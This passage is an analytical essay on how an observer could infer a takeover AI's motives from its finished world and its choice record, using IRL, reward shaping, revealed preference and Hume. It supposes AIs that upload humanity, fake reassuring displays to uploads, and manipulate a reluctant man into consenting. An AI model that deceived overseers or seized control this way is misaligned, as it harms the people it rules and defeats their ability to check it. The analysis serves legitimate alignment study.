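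The far-away vase causes a different problem. The robot knew that Alice had started in one corner and that no sensible route to her goal went near the vase. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she did, and the method gave broken vases a weight close to zero. Many things in the AI's world would likewise have survived whether or not the AI cared about them. If the uploads find that it has never edited anyone's memories, this may only mean that it has never had any reason to. We learn about an agent's scruples from what it was tempted to do and didn't, and a snapshot of the world doesn't show what it was tempted to do.

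The robot did better when Shah and colleagues reran the test without telling it where Alice had started. It gave some weight to routes on which the vase was in her way, concluded that she had spared the vase, and walked around it. But that conclusion rested partly on routes Alice never took. An observer who knows nothing of the AI's early days could credit it with restraint in the same way.

She would also have to guess how long the AI had been at work. When the robot assumed that Alice had been active for longer than she had, it still inferred correctly what to avoid, but it underestimated her interest in apples, because someone keen on apples would pick more than two in a hundred steps. Similarly, eight billion uploads could be the result of a week's work or ten thousand years' work, and the AI would seem much keener on uploading people if it had taken only a week.

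The method also misses anything an agent wants but never had to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people very much want in the atmosphere but did not put there. An AI might want the Sun to exist just as much without ever doing anything that shows it.

### Simulating the past backwards

A program can list every possible past of a small grid, but not of anything much larger. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for such a list by using learned models that run backwards. One model estimates which action the agent has just taken, and another estimates what state the agent was in before that. The program alternates between them to build a plausible past one step at a time. It then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using its current guess about what the agent wants. If the forward run breaks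 a vase that is intact in the observed state, the guess must be wrong, so the program lowers the reward for broken vases. It repeats this process until the backward and forward runs agree.

They tested the program on simulated bodies, including a running figure called the half-cheetah. From one moment of a half-cheetah balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance and to creep forward on that leg, although it sometimes fell on its back. Jumping was harder. One moment in mid-air produced only erratic hops, and it took 50 moments to get close to the original jump. Lindner and colleagues suspect that the balancing pose gives more away because the joints are barely moving, which rules out a somersault. (The program sees the speed of each joint as well as its position, so it has rather more than a photograph.)

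Reasoning about the past did not always help. The researchers also tried a crude method that ignored the past and only tried to stay similar to the observed state. Given one state from running backwards, it scored about 12,400, compared with 5,700 for the full program and 13,400 for the agent they had copied. A runner looks much the same from one moment to the next, so resembling the observed state is most of the task. But the crude method failed to keep a pendulum upright, and it did not come close to reproducing the balancing or the jumping.

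Whether a snapshot reveals a goal therefore depends partly on the goal. If the AI wants a certain condition to last, as a balancing animal does, the finished world may look a lot like what it wants. But the AI may still be working toward its goal, like an animal in mid-leap. A planet full of computers and dormant humans could be what the AI ultimately wants, or preparation for something it hasn't started.

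A more basic difficulty is that any state can be explained perfectly by a reward function that gives 1 point to that state and 0 to every other. According to Lindner and colleagues, a program that had to work out for itself which features matter would probably settle on something like this, because a single state holds too little information to do better. In our case, such a function would mean that the AI wanted exactly this world, down to the last atom. Nothing in the world could refute that explanation, and it doesn't help us predict what the AI would do in any other world.

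Lindner and colleagues avoid it by fixing the features beforehand, using a separate program that learns to summarise states. Our observer would have to draw up her own list of things an AI might care about. If her list includes "humans" but not "whatever fits a certain written definition of a human", no amount of calculation will reveal CelestAI's real motive.

They also acknowledge limits on what a state can reveal. Bob's room may be a mess because he is too busy to clean it, so we can't tell from the mess how clean he would like it to be. Their program also assumes that one agent made the world, but most real environments result from many people interfering with one another. If several AIs built the great computer as a compromise, it might not be what any of them wanted.

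### A calculation with three motives

We don't need to search through every possible reward function to compare a few explanations. Suppose we initially consider three equally likely: the AI values uploads for their own sake, it wants matter and energy but is not allowed to end any mind, or it wants to satisfy human preferences. All the probabilities below are invented.

The first AI would almost certainly upload everyone, so we give the uploaded world a probability of 0.9 if that AI made it. We use 0.8 for the second AI, since it might have found its matter elsewhere, and 0.6 for the third, because many people would rather keep their bodies. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply each AI's starting probability by its figure, then scale the results to add up to 1. If the starting probabilities are equal, the first AI's probability becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.39.

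Once every mind has enough hardware to keep running, all the rest is used to run worlds that the uploaded people chose for themselves. We put the probability of this at 0.7 for an AI that satisfies preferences. An AI that collects uploads might do it, but it might equally use the hardware to make more uploads, so we put the probability at 0.3. An AI that wanted the hardware for itself would hardly ever do it, so we put the probability at 0.01.

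| What the AI wants | Probability of the uploads | Belief after seeing them | Probability of this use of spare hardware | Belief after seeing that too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads for their own sake | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Matter and energy, with a ban on ending minds | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Satisfied preferences | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The destruction of the Earth and the uploading of eight billion people barely changed our minds about which AI was responsible. Each of these AIs had a strong reason to do it, so it favours one of them over another by at most 1.5 to one. What the spare hardware is doing favours the third AI over the second by 70 to one. Once an AI has met its constraints, it uses what is left for what it wants, so we learn more about its preferences from how it uses the surplus than from what it had to do.

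The calculation can only compare the explanations we put into it. Suppose we add an AI that keeps humans for trade, expects them to be fussy customers, and would produce the two observations with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6. If all four explanations start with equal probability, the trader and the AI that satisfies preferences each end up with a probability of 0.38, so humans living under one of them may not be able to tell which it is.

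### Whether the share of resources measures how much an AI cares

An observer who can see how the AI uses its hardware might try to estimate how much it cares about humans from the share of its resources it spends on them. If that share is a millionth, perhaps the AI cares about humans a millionth as much as it cares about everything else.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes on AI takeover objected that an agent need not divide its resources in proportion to how much it values each thing. Someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents will buy only peaches, rather than buying an apple one time in a hundred. Likewise, an AI that slightly likes humans might devote no resources to them.

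What an AI's spending shows about its concern for humans depends on how quickly each extra unit of spending loses value to it. Suppose it gives an amount y to humans and x to everything else, with weights b and a, where b is smaller than a. If its reward function is ax + by, humans get nothing, because every unit is worth more elsewhere. If it is a log x + b log y, each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the best split has y/x = b/a. Only in this case does the ratio of spending equal the ratio of the weights. If it is a√x + b√y, the best split has y/x = (b/a)², so an AI that spends a millionth as much on humans as on everything else gives them a thousandth of the weight.

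Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices in the decisions that actually come up, even for an agent that discovers it has immense resources. He thought that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But he agreed that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive on these grounds.

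If humans get a share and nothing else explains it, we can rule out an AI with the peach-buyer's tastes, but something else easily could explain it. The AI that valued only computing capacity also gave the uploads a share, because of its constraint. If an AI keeps humans for trade, their share depends on what the customers will pay. The size of the share can also understate how much the AI values humans. Parents who care about their children's health still spend very little of their income on vaccinations, because vaccinations are cheap.

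An AI could like humans and still leave no trace of it in the world it makes. The same reader considered a noisily rational AI, like Alice, that has to carry out a plan with many steps. Suppose it favours humans in one quick choice out of a hundred, a number invented for illustration. If saving them takes five such choices in a row, each independent of the others, it will save them about once in ten billion attempts. An observer who found no humans therefore could not conclude that the AI had no fondness for them. Knowing whether the AI devoted more resources to humans as its own resources grew would help her, but she would need to see the world more than once to find out.

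### Hume on inferring a maker from the world

Theologians faced the problem of inferring a maker's preferences from its work long before there were computers. According to the design argument, the order in nature shows that an intelligent being made the world. Many who accepted this argument also inferred what the being was like and what it would do next.

In *Of a Particular Providence and of a Future State*, Hume has a friend argue that we may never credit a cause with more than its effect requires. If we see ten ounces rise on one side of a pair of scales, we know the weight on the other side exceeds ten ounces, but we have no reason to think it exceeds a hundred. We reached the same kind of lower limit for the AI that valued only capacity.

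The friend's more important claim is that we can't infer a maker from the world and then use that maker to infer new facts about the world. If everything we know about the maker comes from what it has made, we have no further knowledge from which to predict what it will make next. Hume then raises the obvious objection. When we see a half-finished house with bricks and mortar lying about, we infer that builders are at work and that the house will soon have a roof. When we see one human footprint on a beach, we infer that there was a second, which the sea has washed away. The friend answers that these inferences rely on what we already know about people. We have met builders, and we know that people usually have two feet. We have no such knowledge about a maker that is the only one of its kind.

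How far this applies to a superintelligence depends on how much it resembles things we know better. It is less isolated than Hume's deity, because people made it and had already made weaker AIs. If it is enough like them, our observer can use what she knows about them to infer what it wants, as someone who has met builders can when looking at a building. If it has changed beyond recognition, she can judge only from the world it made.

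Hume's friend goes further and says that we can't even infer from the maker's character that it will carry on as before. He doesn't deny that we can learn from experience, so the uploads may expect tomorrow to resemble today, as people expect the sun to rise. But they would be relying on habit, which is least useful when something new happens, such as a customer arriving.

In the *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Hume has a sceptic called Philo suggest several possible makers of the world. It could be the clumsy first attempt of an infant deity who then abandoned it, the work of a senile deity, or the joint work of several makers. Or the maker could be like a ship's carpenter who seems a genius until we learn that he is a dull man copying a design that others improved over centuries. An AI that uploads people out of a learned habit would resemble this carpenter. Philo also doubts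 that we could tell how good the world is, since a peasant who has heard only one poem can't say where it ranks among poems. Our observer has the same problem, having never seen the other worlds in the AI's feasible set. Philo's opponent, Cleanthes, replies that all of these stories still involve a designer. He is right, but the uploads want to know whether their designer wanted the world it made.

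Later in the *Dialogues*, Philo asks what we can infer about the maker's character from a world that contains both good and evil. *Hume's Version of the Problem of Evil in Part XI of the Dialogues* (exapologist, 2008) sets out the four possibilities: the causes of the world are perfectly good, perfectly evil, some good and some evil, or neither. Purely good or purely evil causes would poorly explain the mixture, and good and evil causes in conflict would poorly explain why the world runs so regularly. The remaining possibility is that the causes are indifferent to good and evil.

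If the uploads found their lives a mixture of comfort and neglect, the same reasoning would suggest that the AI wanted the hardware and was merely forbidden to kill them. But a kind maker with limited options also produces mixed results. Although one man's death alone on an empty planet looks like neglect, it resulted from CelestAI's consent rule. Philo's argument therefore works only to the extent that we know what else the maker could have done.

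### Where the probabilities come from

The column of invented probabilities is the weakest part of our calculation with three motives. We said that an AI that wanted hardware for itself would let people use the surplus one time in a hundred, but it is unclear how anyone could know that.

The philosopher Elliott Sober raises this difficulty for the design argument. To test the claim that a designer made the vertebrate eye, we need to know how probable such an eye would be if there were a designer, and that depends on what the designer wanted and could do. We can always make the probability high by supposing that it wanted exactly that eye, but then we have assumed what we set out to discover. This is much like choosing the reward function that gives its one point to the observed state. Sober (2007), in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, also criticizes the popular argument that the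 many imperfect organs in nature refute the idea of a designer, because it too needs an assumption about the designer's aims. Sober concludes that such assumptions need evidence of their own.

*Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) argues that his standard is too strict because it would rule out some plainly valid everyday reasoning, and that the design argument fails because it conflicts with the evidence, not because it is untestable. This has some appeal. An archaeologist who digs up a carved object of unknown purpose can tell that somebody made it, and may work out its purpose by trying one guess after another. But she already knows a great deal about the people who carve things, which was Hume's point about the footprint.

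Our figures for the three motives are partly deduced and partly guessed. For an AI that wants only computing capacity, letting people use the surplus is a pure loss, so a probability near zero follows from the description of the motive. The 0.3 for an AI that values uploads is much closer to a guess, because it depends on whether the AI prefers more uploads or happier ones. If we change it to 0.6, the probability that the AI values uploads becomes 0.56 and the probability that it satisfies preferences becomes 0.43, so valuing uploads becomes the most likely motive. The probability that the AI wants only computing capacity stays low and hardly changes.

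### The observer inside the computer

So far the observer has been able to inspect the hardware. One of the uploads would find it harder to infer the AI's preferences. She might start by taking her own existence as a sign that the AI wanted to keep her.

Philosophers have argued about this kind of inference about the laws of physics. Sober (2018), in *The Design Argument*, discusses the fine-tuning argument, which starts from the fact that life could not exist if certain physical constants had been more than slightly different. Some people take that as evidence that somebody set them. Sober had earlier objected that we could never have observed constants that rule out life, so observing the ones we have is not evidence either way. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that this reasoning would make us reject inferences that are obviously correct. If a whole squad of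 expert marksmen fires at a prisoner and misses, he should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he would not be alive to consider the question if they had hit him. Weisberg thinks Sober treated the wrong facts as background assumptions, so they no longer counted as evidence.

Suppose one AI would keep everybody and another would keep a random one person in a hundred. If the upload treats her survival as evidence, it favours the first AI by 100 to one, but if she treats it as something she was bound to find, it favours neither. Weisberg's view that survival counts as evidence seems stronger here, because the upload could have said before the scan how likely each AI was to keep her. But she learns only that the AI probably keeps everybody. All three AIs in our calculation would do that, so her survival doesn't help her distinguish between them.

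To tell those apart, she needs to know what the spare hardware is doing, but she can't check directly because the AI produces everything she sees. A display may show every spare processor running a world that somebody chose, but it shows only what the AI wants her to see. Suppose that calm minds take less computing power to run, and so the AI that wants the hardware for itself would fake this display half the time. (The number is again invented, and we assume that the other two AIs are honest.) The probability of the reassuring display under that motive rises from 0.01 to about 0.5. We then assign a probability of 0.25 to the AI that values uploads, 0.37 to the one that wants hardware and 0.38 to the one that satisfies preferences. Before we allowed for faking, the same display had nearly ruled out the AI that wants hardware.

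Some facts would be hidden from her even if the AI faked nothing. If the AI runs her for one second in every century, she won't notice the gaps, because she isn't running during them. She can't tell how fast she is running either, so she doesn't know whether the AI gives her a lot of computing power or very little. If it created her inside the computer, she may not even know that the world was ever different. Lindner and colleagues warn that their own program could in principle make a similar mistake, by inferring that the world had always been as it is now and that the agent had done nothing.

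She could look for evidence that is hard to fake. Some mathematical problems are very hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check, so she might ask the AI to solve one and check the answer herself. A correct answer would suggest that the AI had used substantial computing power at her request, unless it knew a shortcut that humans had missed. But she would be checking the answer on the AI's hardware, with a mind that the AI could alter to make any answer look right. A rule like CelestAI's would prevent it from altering her mind without her consent, but she would have only the AI's word that such a rule existed.

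## What a record of choices shows if the AI is rational

Suppose the observer has a record of every action the AI took and the options it had each time. Suppose too that the AI knows what each option would lead to and always takes one that it ranks at least as high as any other. These assumptions are generous, so any doubt that remains under them will also remain for an observer with worse evidence. Economists have studied similar records of shoppers' choices since the 1930s.

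### Consistent purchases

Revealed preference theory began in 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, a number that stands for how much someone values a thing. Nobody could measure utility, so he proposed a condition on purchases alone, which anyone could observe. If a shopper buys bread and cheese when she could have afforded fish, she must never buy fish when she could have afforded the bread and cheese.

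The table applies the condition to two imaginary AIs. Each has 10 units of energy a year to spend on telescopes and on server halls for uploads, and the amount of energy that a telescope or a server hall requires changes from year to year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a server hall | 1 | 2 |
| Price of a telescope | 2 | 1 |
| The steady AI buys | 6 halls, 2 telescopes | 2 halls, 6 telescopes |
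| Cost of its other year's purchase at this year's prices | 14 | 14 |
| The erratic AI buys | 2 halls, 4 telescopes | 4 halls, 2 telescopes |
| Cost of its other year's purchase at this year's prices | 8 | 8 |

The steady AI passes because, in each year, the other year's purchase would have exceeded its budget. The erratic AI fails because it twice passed up a combination that would have left 2 units to spare. In year 1 it bought 2 halls and 4 telescopes when it could have bought 4 halls and 2 telescopes, and in year 2 it did the reverse. No fixed ranking in which more is better can explain both purchases.

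Beck (2024) traces the theory's later development in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added further conditions, enough to recover everything the older theory had implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. He proved that a function on which more is always better fits the list if and only if the list contains no loop in which the buyer could each time have afforded the next purchase instead, at least once with money left over. The erratic AI's two purchases form such a loop.

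For the steady AI, with h halls and t telescopes, Afriat's construction can give a utility equal to the smaller of h + 2t and 2h + t. Both of its purchases then score 10, and nothing else it could afford would have scored more. But the function h^0.37 + t^0.37 fits the purchases just as well, apart from rounding. Under Afriat's function, the AI would have been equally content in year 1 with ten halls and no telescopes, while under the other function it would have been clearly worse off. More purchases at other prices would narrow the range of functions that fit, but they would still concern only halls and telescopes. An AI that cares about uploads and an AI that houses them for a customer could both buy halls with perfect consistency.

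### Manners and beliefs

The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that people who follow a social rule may act as if they had preferences that they don't have. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that we can't even tell whether choices are consistent without knowing the objectives, values or norms behind them. Sen imagined a dinner guest who would like an apple. If one apple is left in the basket, she politely takes nothing, but if there are two, she takes one. Judged by her choices alone, she prefers taking nothing to taking an apple, and then the reverse, so she fails Samuelson's condition, though her behaviour isn't odd.

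An AI that cuts down a forest when there are two, but leaves the last one standing, would produce the same pattern. It might be following a rule against taking the last of anything, or keeping the forest as a specimen for a collector.

An economist can repair the theory by counting "the last apple" and "an apple with another beside it" as different goods. Dowding (2002), in *Revealed Preference and External Reference*, accepts that we have to look beyond the choices to the motives, but sees no conflict between this and the standard theory of rational choice. It is hard to know where to stop making such distinctions, though. If an apple on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday are also different goods, no record can fail the test.

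The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example that Beck uses, Sam swallows a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado, so his choice doesn't show that he likes wasabi. Our AI makes no such mistakes, but some of its choices must depend on probabilities. Suppose it spends 10 units making the uploads comfortable because a buyer may turn up. That makes sense if it expects a price of 100 and a one in ten chance of a buyer, but it makes just as much sense if it expects a price of 10,000 and a one in a thousand chance. The spending depends on the price times the probability, so we can't work out either one from the spending alone.

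*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) concedes that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe the options, so preferences can remain patterns in choice. As Beck reports Thoma's proposal, the description should match what the agent believes about the options and include any feature that would change what the agent chooses. This settles how much detail to include: for the dinner guest, the description includes "last in the basket" but not "on a Tuesday". Beck replies that a feature changes someone's choice only because her preferences respond to it. An economist who follows Thoma's rule is therefore still collecting information about motives, even if she calls it describing the options.

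Beck also borrows a case from Thoma, about a woman who drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting, to steady her nerves. Someone who had seen her only on ordinary days would say that she prefers coffee. That fits the record but misdescribes what produces her choices. Thoma could answer that the pattern includes what the woman would choose before a meeting. But whichever philosopher is right about what a preference is, this observer would still have to infer that choice, just as an observer has to infer the babysitter's plan for a fever. The uploads have to make the same kind of inference about the AI, because they have only seen it in ordinary circumstances.

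### Working back to a reward function

The AI's actions also differ from a shopper's because each one affects what it can do next. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from such a sequence of actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain that a robot's goal is often easier to state than the steps for reaching it, but that even for a job as simple as inserting a peg using a camera, the goal is hard to write as a formula. Engineers therefore try to have the machine infer the goal from demonstrations.

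Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make an observed policy the best one. A small version of our scenario illustrates their method. Humanity can be in three states, which we call bodies, scanned and uploaded. Each year the AI either moves everyone to the next state or waits. It values a reward one year from now at γ = 0.9 times the same reward today. Waiting gives no reward, scanning gives r₁, uploading gives r₂, and there are no further rewards after uploading.

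According to the record, the AI moved on both times without waiting. We can compare each move with a year's delay:

- In the scanned state, uploading at once is worth r₂ and uploading a year later is worth 0.9r₂. The AI was right not to wait if r₂ ≥ 0.
- In the bodies state, scanning at once and uploading the next year is worth r₁ + 0.9r₂. A year's delay multiplies this by 0.9, so the AI was right not to wait if r₁ + 0.9r₂ ≥ 0.

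Ng and Russell's theorem does this for any finite number of states. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the rewards for being in each state. P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under action a. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹ adds up all the discounted future rewards. The formula means that the agent could never gain by leaving its policy for one step and then returning to it.

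Many rewards satisfy our two inequalities. With r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, the AI wants uploads. With r₁ = −0.8 and r₂ = 1, it detests scanning people but puts up with it to get the uploads. With r₁ = 1 and r₂ = 0, it enjoys the scanning and gets nothing from the uploads. With both at 0, it cares about nothing, so all its options are equally good. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits any behaviour. Amin and Singh point out that further observations can never rule it out, since an agent with no preferences may happen to behave exactly like one that has them.

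Ng and Russell proposed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the record. The observer adds up the margins by which each recorded action beats the next-best one, subtracts λ times the size of the rewards to favor simple explanations, and picks the rewards with the highest result. In our example the two margins add up to 0.1r₁ + 0.19r₂. Suppose r₁ and r₂ must lie between −1 and 1. If λ is 0.15, the rule gives a reward of 1 for uploading and 0 for scanning. If λ is 0.05, it gives 1 for each. If λ is 0.2, it gives 0 for both, which again describes an AI that cares about nothing. The observer can't determine from the record which λ to use.

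Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, note two more drawbacks of the rule. It needs a good estimate of the whole policy, which is hard to get if the agent seldom visits some states. It also has no margin to widen when two actions tie. They instead compute a probability for each possible reward function. This keeps rival explanations under consideration, though the results depend on how likely the observer initially thought each reward was.

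Maximum-entropy methods exclude the zero reward by assuming the agent makes mistakes. Entropy measures randomness, and these methods assume behaviour is as random as the evidence permits. As in Shah and colleagues' model of Alice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions, but here Q includes a bonus for keeping later actions random. As with Alice's room, the observer looks for the reward function that makes the evidence most probable. An agent with zero reward would wait about half the time, so it would move on promptly twenty times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

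This works well for people, who make mistakes. But the observer learns how much an agent prefers one action to another from how often it takes the worse one, and our AI never does. Whatever rewards she tries, larger ones would make its error-free record slightly more probable. She has to set a limit on their size, and that limit determines how strong the AI's preferences seem.

### Moving the reward to an earlier step

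Even an observer who rejects the zero reward can't tell which step the AI is rewarded for. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999, in work on reward shaping, which engineers use to give a learning machine some encouragement along the way. Give each state a number Φ, called its potential, with 0 for any state where everything ends. Then change the reward for each step to

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

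Take any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The change adds this to its total reward:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. The last term shrinks to zero as the powers of γ do, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every path from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the path that was best before is still best.

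In our example, suppose the original reward is 1 for reaching the uploaded state and 0 otherwise, and the potentials of the bodies, scanned and uploaded states are 0, 1 and 0.

| What the AI does | Original reward | Calculation | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans everyone | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 | 0.9 |
| Uploads everyone | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Waits while people have bodies | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
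| Waits after scanning | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 | −0.1 |

The new reward gives the AI 0.9 for scanning and nothing for uploading, yet the AI behaves exactly as before. Counted from the start, its total is 0.9 under either reward. Once everyone is scanned, it still uploads them promptly, because waiting a year would lower its total by 0.1. Waiting a year would have lowered the total by the same amount under the original reward, since the upload would have been worth 0.9 instead of 1.

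An observer who settled on the new reward would report that the AI likes scanning people and uploads them only to avoid a storage penalty. The old and new rewards rank all possible futures from a given start in the same order, just as a builder may do the same work whether the client pays on signing or on completion. For predicting the AI, then, the two rewards seem to differ only in notation. But the distinction between final and instrumental goals was supposed to tell us which part of the process the AI values for its own sake. A person can enjoy cooking more than eating, and if there is a similar fact about the AI, the record doesn't show it.

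### What different environments can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what different kinds of evidence leave undetermined about an agent's reward function, even with unlimited data. If an agent errs in the way maximum-entropy methods assume, knowing its whole policy in one environment leaves two ambiguities, one of which is shaping. Shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, so observing the agent in other environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, as long as the agent discounts the future at the same known rate.

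The other ambiguity concerns actions with uncertain results. Suppose the uploading machine works nine times in ten and kills the person the other time. An AI that values a success at 1 and a death at 0 expects 0.9 from each attempt. So does an AI that values a success at 0 and a death at 9. With only this machine available, they behave identically, even though one wants people uploaded and the other wants them dead. Offering them a second machine that kills one person in five would reveal the difference. The AI that values successes would expect 0.8 from it and keep the first machine, while the AI that values deaths would expect 1.8 and switch.

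Such a switch can also make a prediction fail. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment may be wrong by any amount wherever the odds of those outcomes have changed. An observer who had learned the AI's preferred actions from the old machine could not predict what the AI would do with the new one.

Amin and Singh asked how much an experimenter could learn by choosing the environments. They attach rewards only to states, so shaping doesn't arise in their problem. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y that lies on the way. We can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent settles for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, we also learn something about how much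 it values each.

For an experimenter who can arrange any environment at all, they give a procedure that finds the whole reward function. She begins by offering choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, until she has found the agent's favourite state and its least favourite. Then she offers every other state for certain against a gamble between those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent no longer minds which it gets. If our AI liked uploaded best and bodies least, and would accept either "scanned" for certain or a 30 per cent chance of "uploaded" with "bodies" otherwise, then "scanned" would be worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision she wants. Only the units stay open, since rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same behaviour as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. (The agent that cares about nothing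 also remains possible, as always.)

Amin and Singh tried a less powerful experimenter on simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many variants they tried gave a value that was off by more than 5 points for some square. They found that it worked well to keep adding mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, to predict behaviour in new ones. Most earlier work had aimed only to imitate an agent's behaviour in a familiar setting.

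No one can build mazes to test an AI that no one can oppose. But if the AI has spread to a million planets, some rich in metal and some poor, some inhabited and some empty, its record contains many natural experiments. The record still won't contain the full range of gambles that Amin and Singh's procedure needs, because the AI decides where to go.

An AI's preferences are harder to infer from its choices if it is rational. Skalse and colleagues found that the recorded paths of a perfect agent leave more uncertainty about its rewards than almost any other evidence they studied. An agent that sometimes errs does so more often when two options are close in value, so we can estimate from its errors how close they are. A perfect agent's choices show only which option it ranks higher. It also stays out of states it has no reason to enter, so the record is consistent with almost any rewards in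 those states.

### A ban or a dislike

Suppose the AI never ended a mind anywhere in the record, and the most it ever stood to gain by doing so was 1 unit. It may be under a ban on killing that applies whatever the gain. Or it may dislike killing as much as it would like gaining 1,000 units, or only 2. In each of these cases, it would have refused every time.

The AI might even want the humans gone. Suppose a world without them would give it a reward of 50 a year for ever, which is worth 500 at γ = 0.9, but killing them would carry a penalty of 1,000. Killing them would then be worth −1,000 + 0.9 × 500 = −550, so it never kills anyone. It would still be very glad if a meteor killed them. Skalse and colleagues allow for this in their result about states the agent never enters, where the rewards can be very high provided that the step into those states is bad enough to keep the agent out.

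To tell a ban from a dislike, the observer has to find occasions in the record when the two would lead to different actions. The table compares an AI that cares only about hardware and has a ban covering only its own actions with an AI that loses 1,000 units whenever a mind ends for any reason.

| Situation | AI under a ban | AI that dislikes minds ending |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a mind would gain it 1 unit | Refuses | Refuses |
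| Ending a mind would gain it 2,000 units | Refuses | Ends the mind |
| A meteor will destroy one mind, and deflecting it costs 10 units | Does nothing | Deflects it |
| A project has a one-in-a-million chance of ending a mind | Applies a fixed limit on risk, whatever the gain | Goes ahead if it gains more than 0.001 units |
| Someone offers to remove whatever stops it from killing | Accepts, if the ban lets it | Refuses, because it would later end minds |

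The meteor case is the most promising of these, because accidents happen without anyone arranging them. An AI that gives up resources to protect people from accidents is probably motivated by more than a ban on killing. But a broader ban might also require it to prevent deaths, and an AI that kept humans for trade would protect them too.

The record may also show how the AI acts near the limits of what it is allowed to do. If CelestAI disliked uploading reluctant people, it would have had no reason to ply Lars with drink. Someone who saw only the finished world would see that Lars had been uploaded with his consent on file, but wouldn't see the drinking.

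### Which of the six explanations the record could separate

A complete record could distinguish an AI that values uploads for their own sake, one that satisfies preferences and one that wants matter and energy but is forbidden to end a mind, but only if it included occasions when these aims conflicted. Suppose some uploads asked for their bodies back, and this would take slightly more matter and energy than running them. The AI that satisfies preferences would agree, and the other two would refuse. Our earlier test with a slightly richer empty planet would distinguish those two, since the AI that wants matter and energy would take the planet and the AI that values uploads would not.

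An AI that is carrying out an instruction is harder to identify because, until somebody changes the order, it does just what it would do if the goal were its own. If whoever gave the order died without revising it, even a perfect record may never show the difference. Trade has a similar problem, because an AI with fussy customers may treat the uploads just as an AI that satisfies preferences would. The two would behave differently only if the chance of a sale changed, for example because the AI had searched everywhere it could reach and found nobody to trade with. If it then stopped spending anything on the uploads' comfort, we would know it had kept them comfortable for the sake of a sale.

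We can't learn from the record whether the AI wants anything, because we assumed at the outset that it chooses by a ranking of its own. Perfect consistency wouldn't justify that assumption either. If training had given the AI only a habit of acting as a consistent agent would, its choices would still pass Samuelson's test, and we could still use Afriat's construction to find a utility function that fits them.

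## What is left open when its rationality and beliefs are unknown

When we used the record, we assumed that the AI always takes the option it ranks highest and that it knows what each option will lead to. An observer who has only the record can't check either assumption. A student who fails an exam, for example, may have wanted to pass but revised badly, or may have failed on purpose. We can usually tell which without much thought because we know a good deal about students, but we know much less about superintelligences.

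### Any motive fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) worked out how serious this problem is in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about machines that try to learn what humans want, but their proof also applies to agents that aren't human. In their notation, a planner p applied to a reward function R gives the agent's policy π, so p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the whole policy. She can already predict everything the agent does, so watching it for longer would teach her nothing.

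Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every R. So if an AI uploads all of humanity, some planner makes this consistent with a love of uploads, a love of tin cans or a wish to leave everybody alone. Researchers call results like this "no free lunch" theorems because they show that no method can reach a conclusion without making assumptions.

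Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three explanations that fit any policy. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 point to the action the AI takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. In our scenario, scanning earns a point while people still have bodies, and uploading earns a point once the AI has scanned them.

| Reward function | Planner | What this implies about the AI |
|---|---|---|
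| R_π | Takes the action with the most points | It wants to upload people and does so perfectly |
| −R_π | Takes the action with the fewest points | It wants to do anything but upload people, and gets this perfectly wrong |
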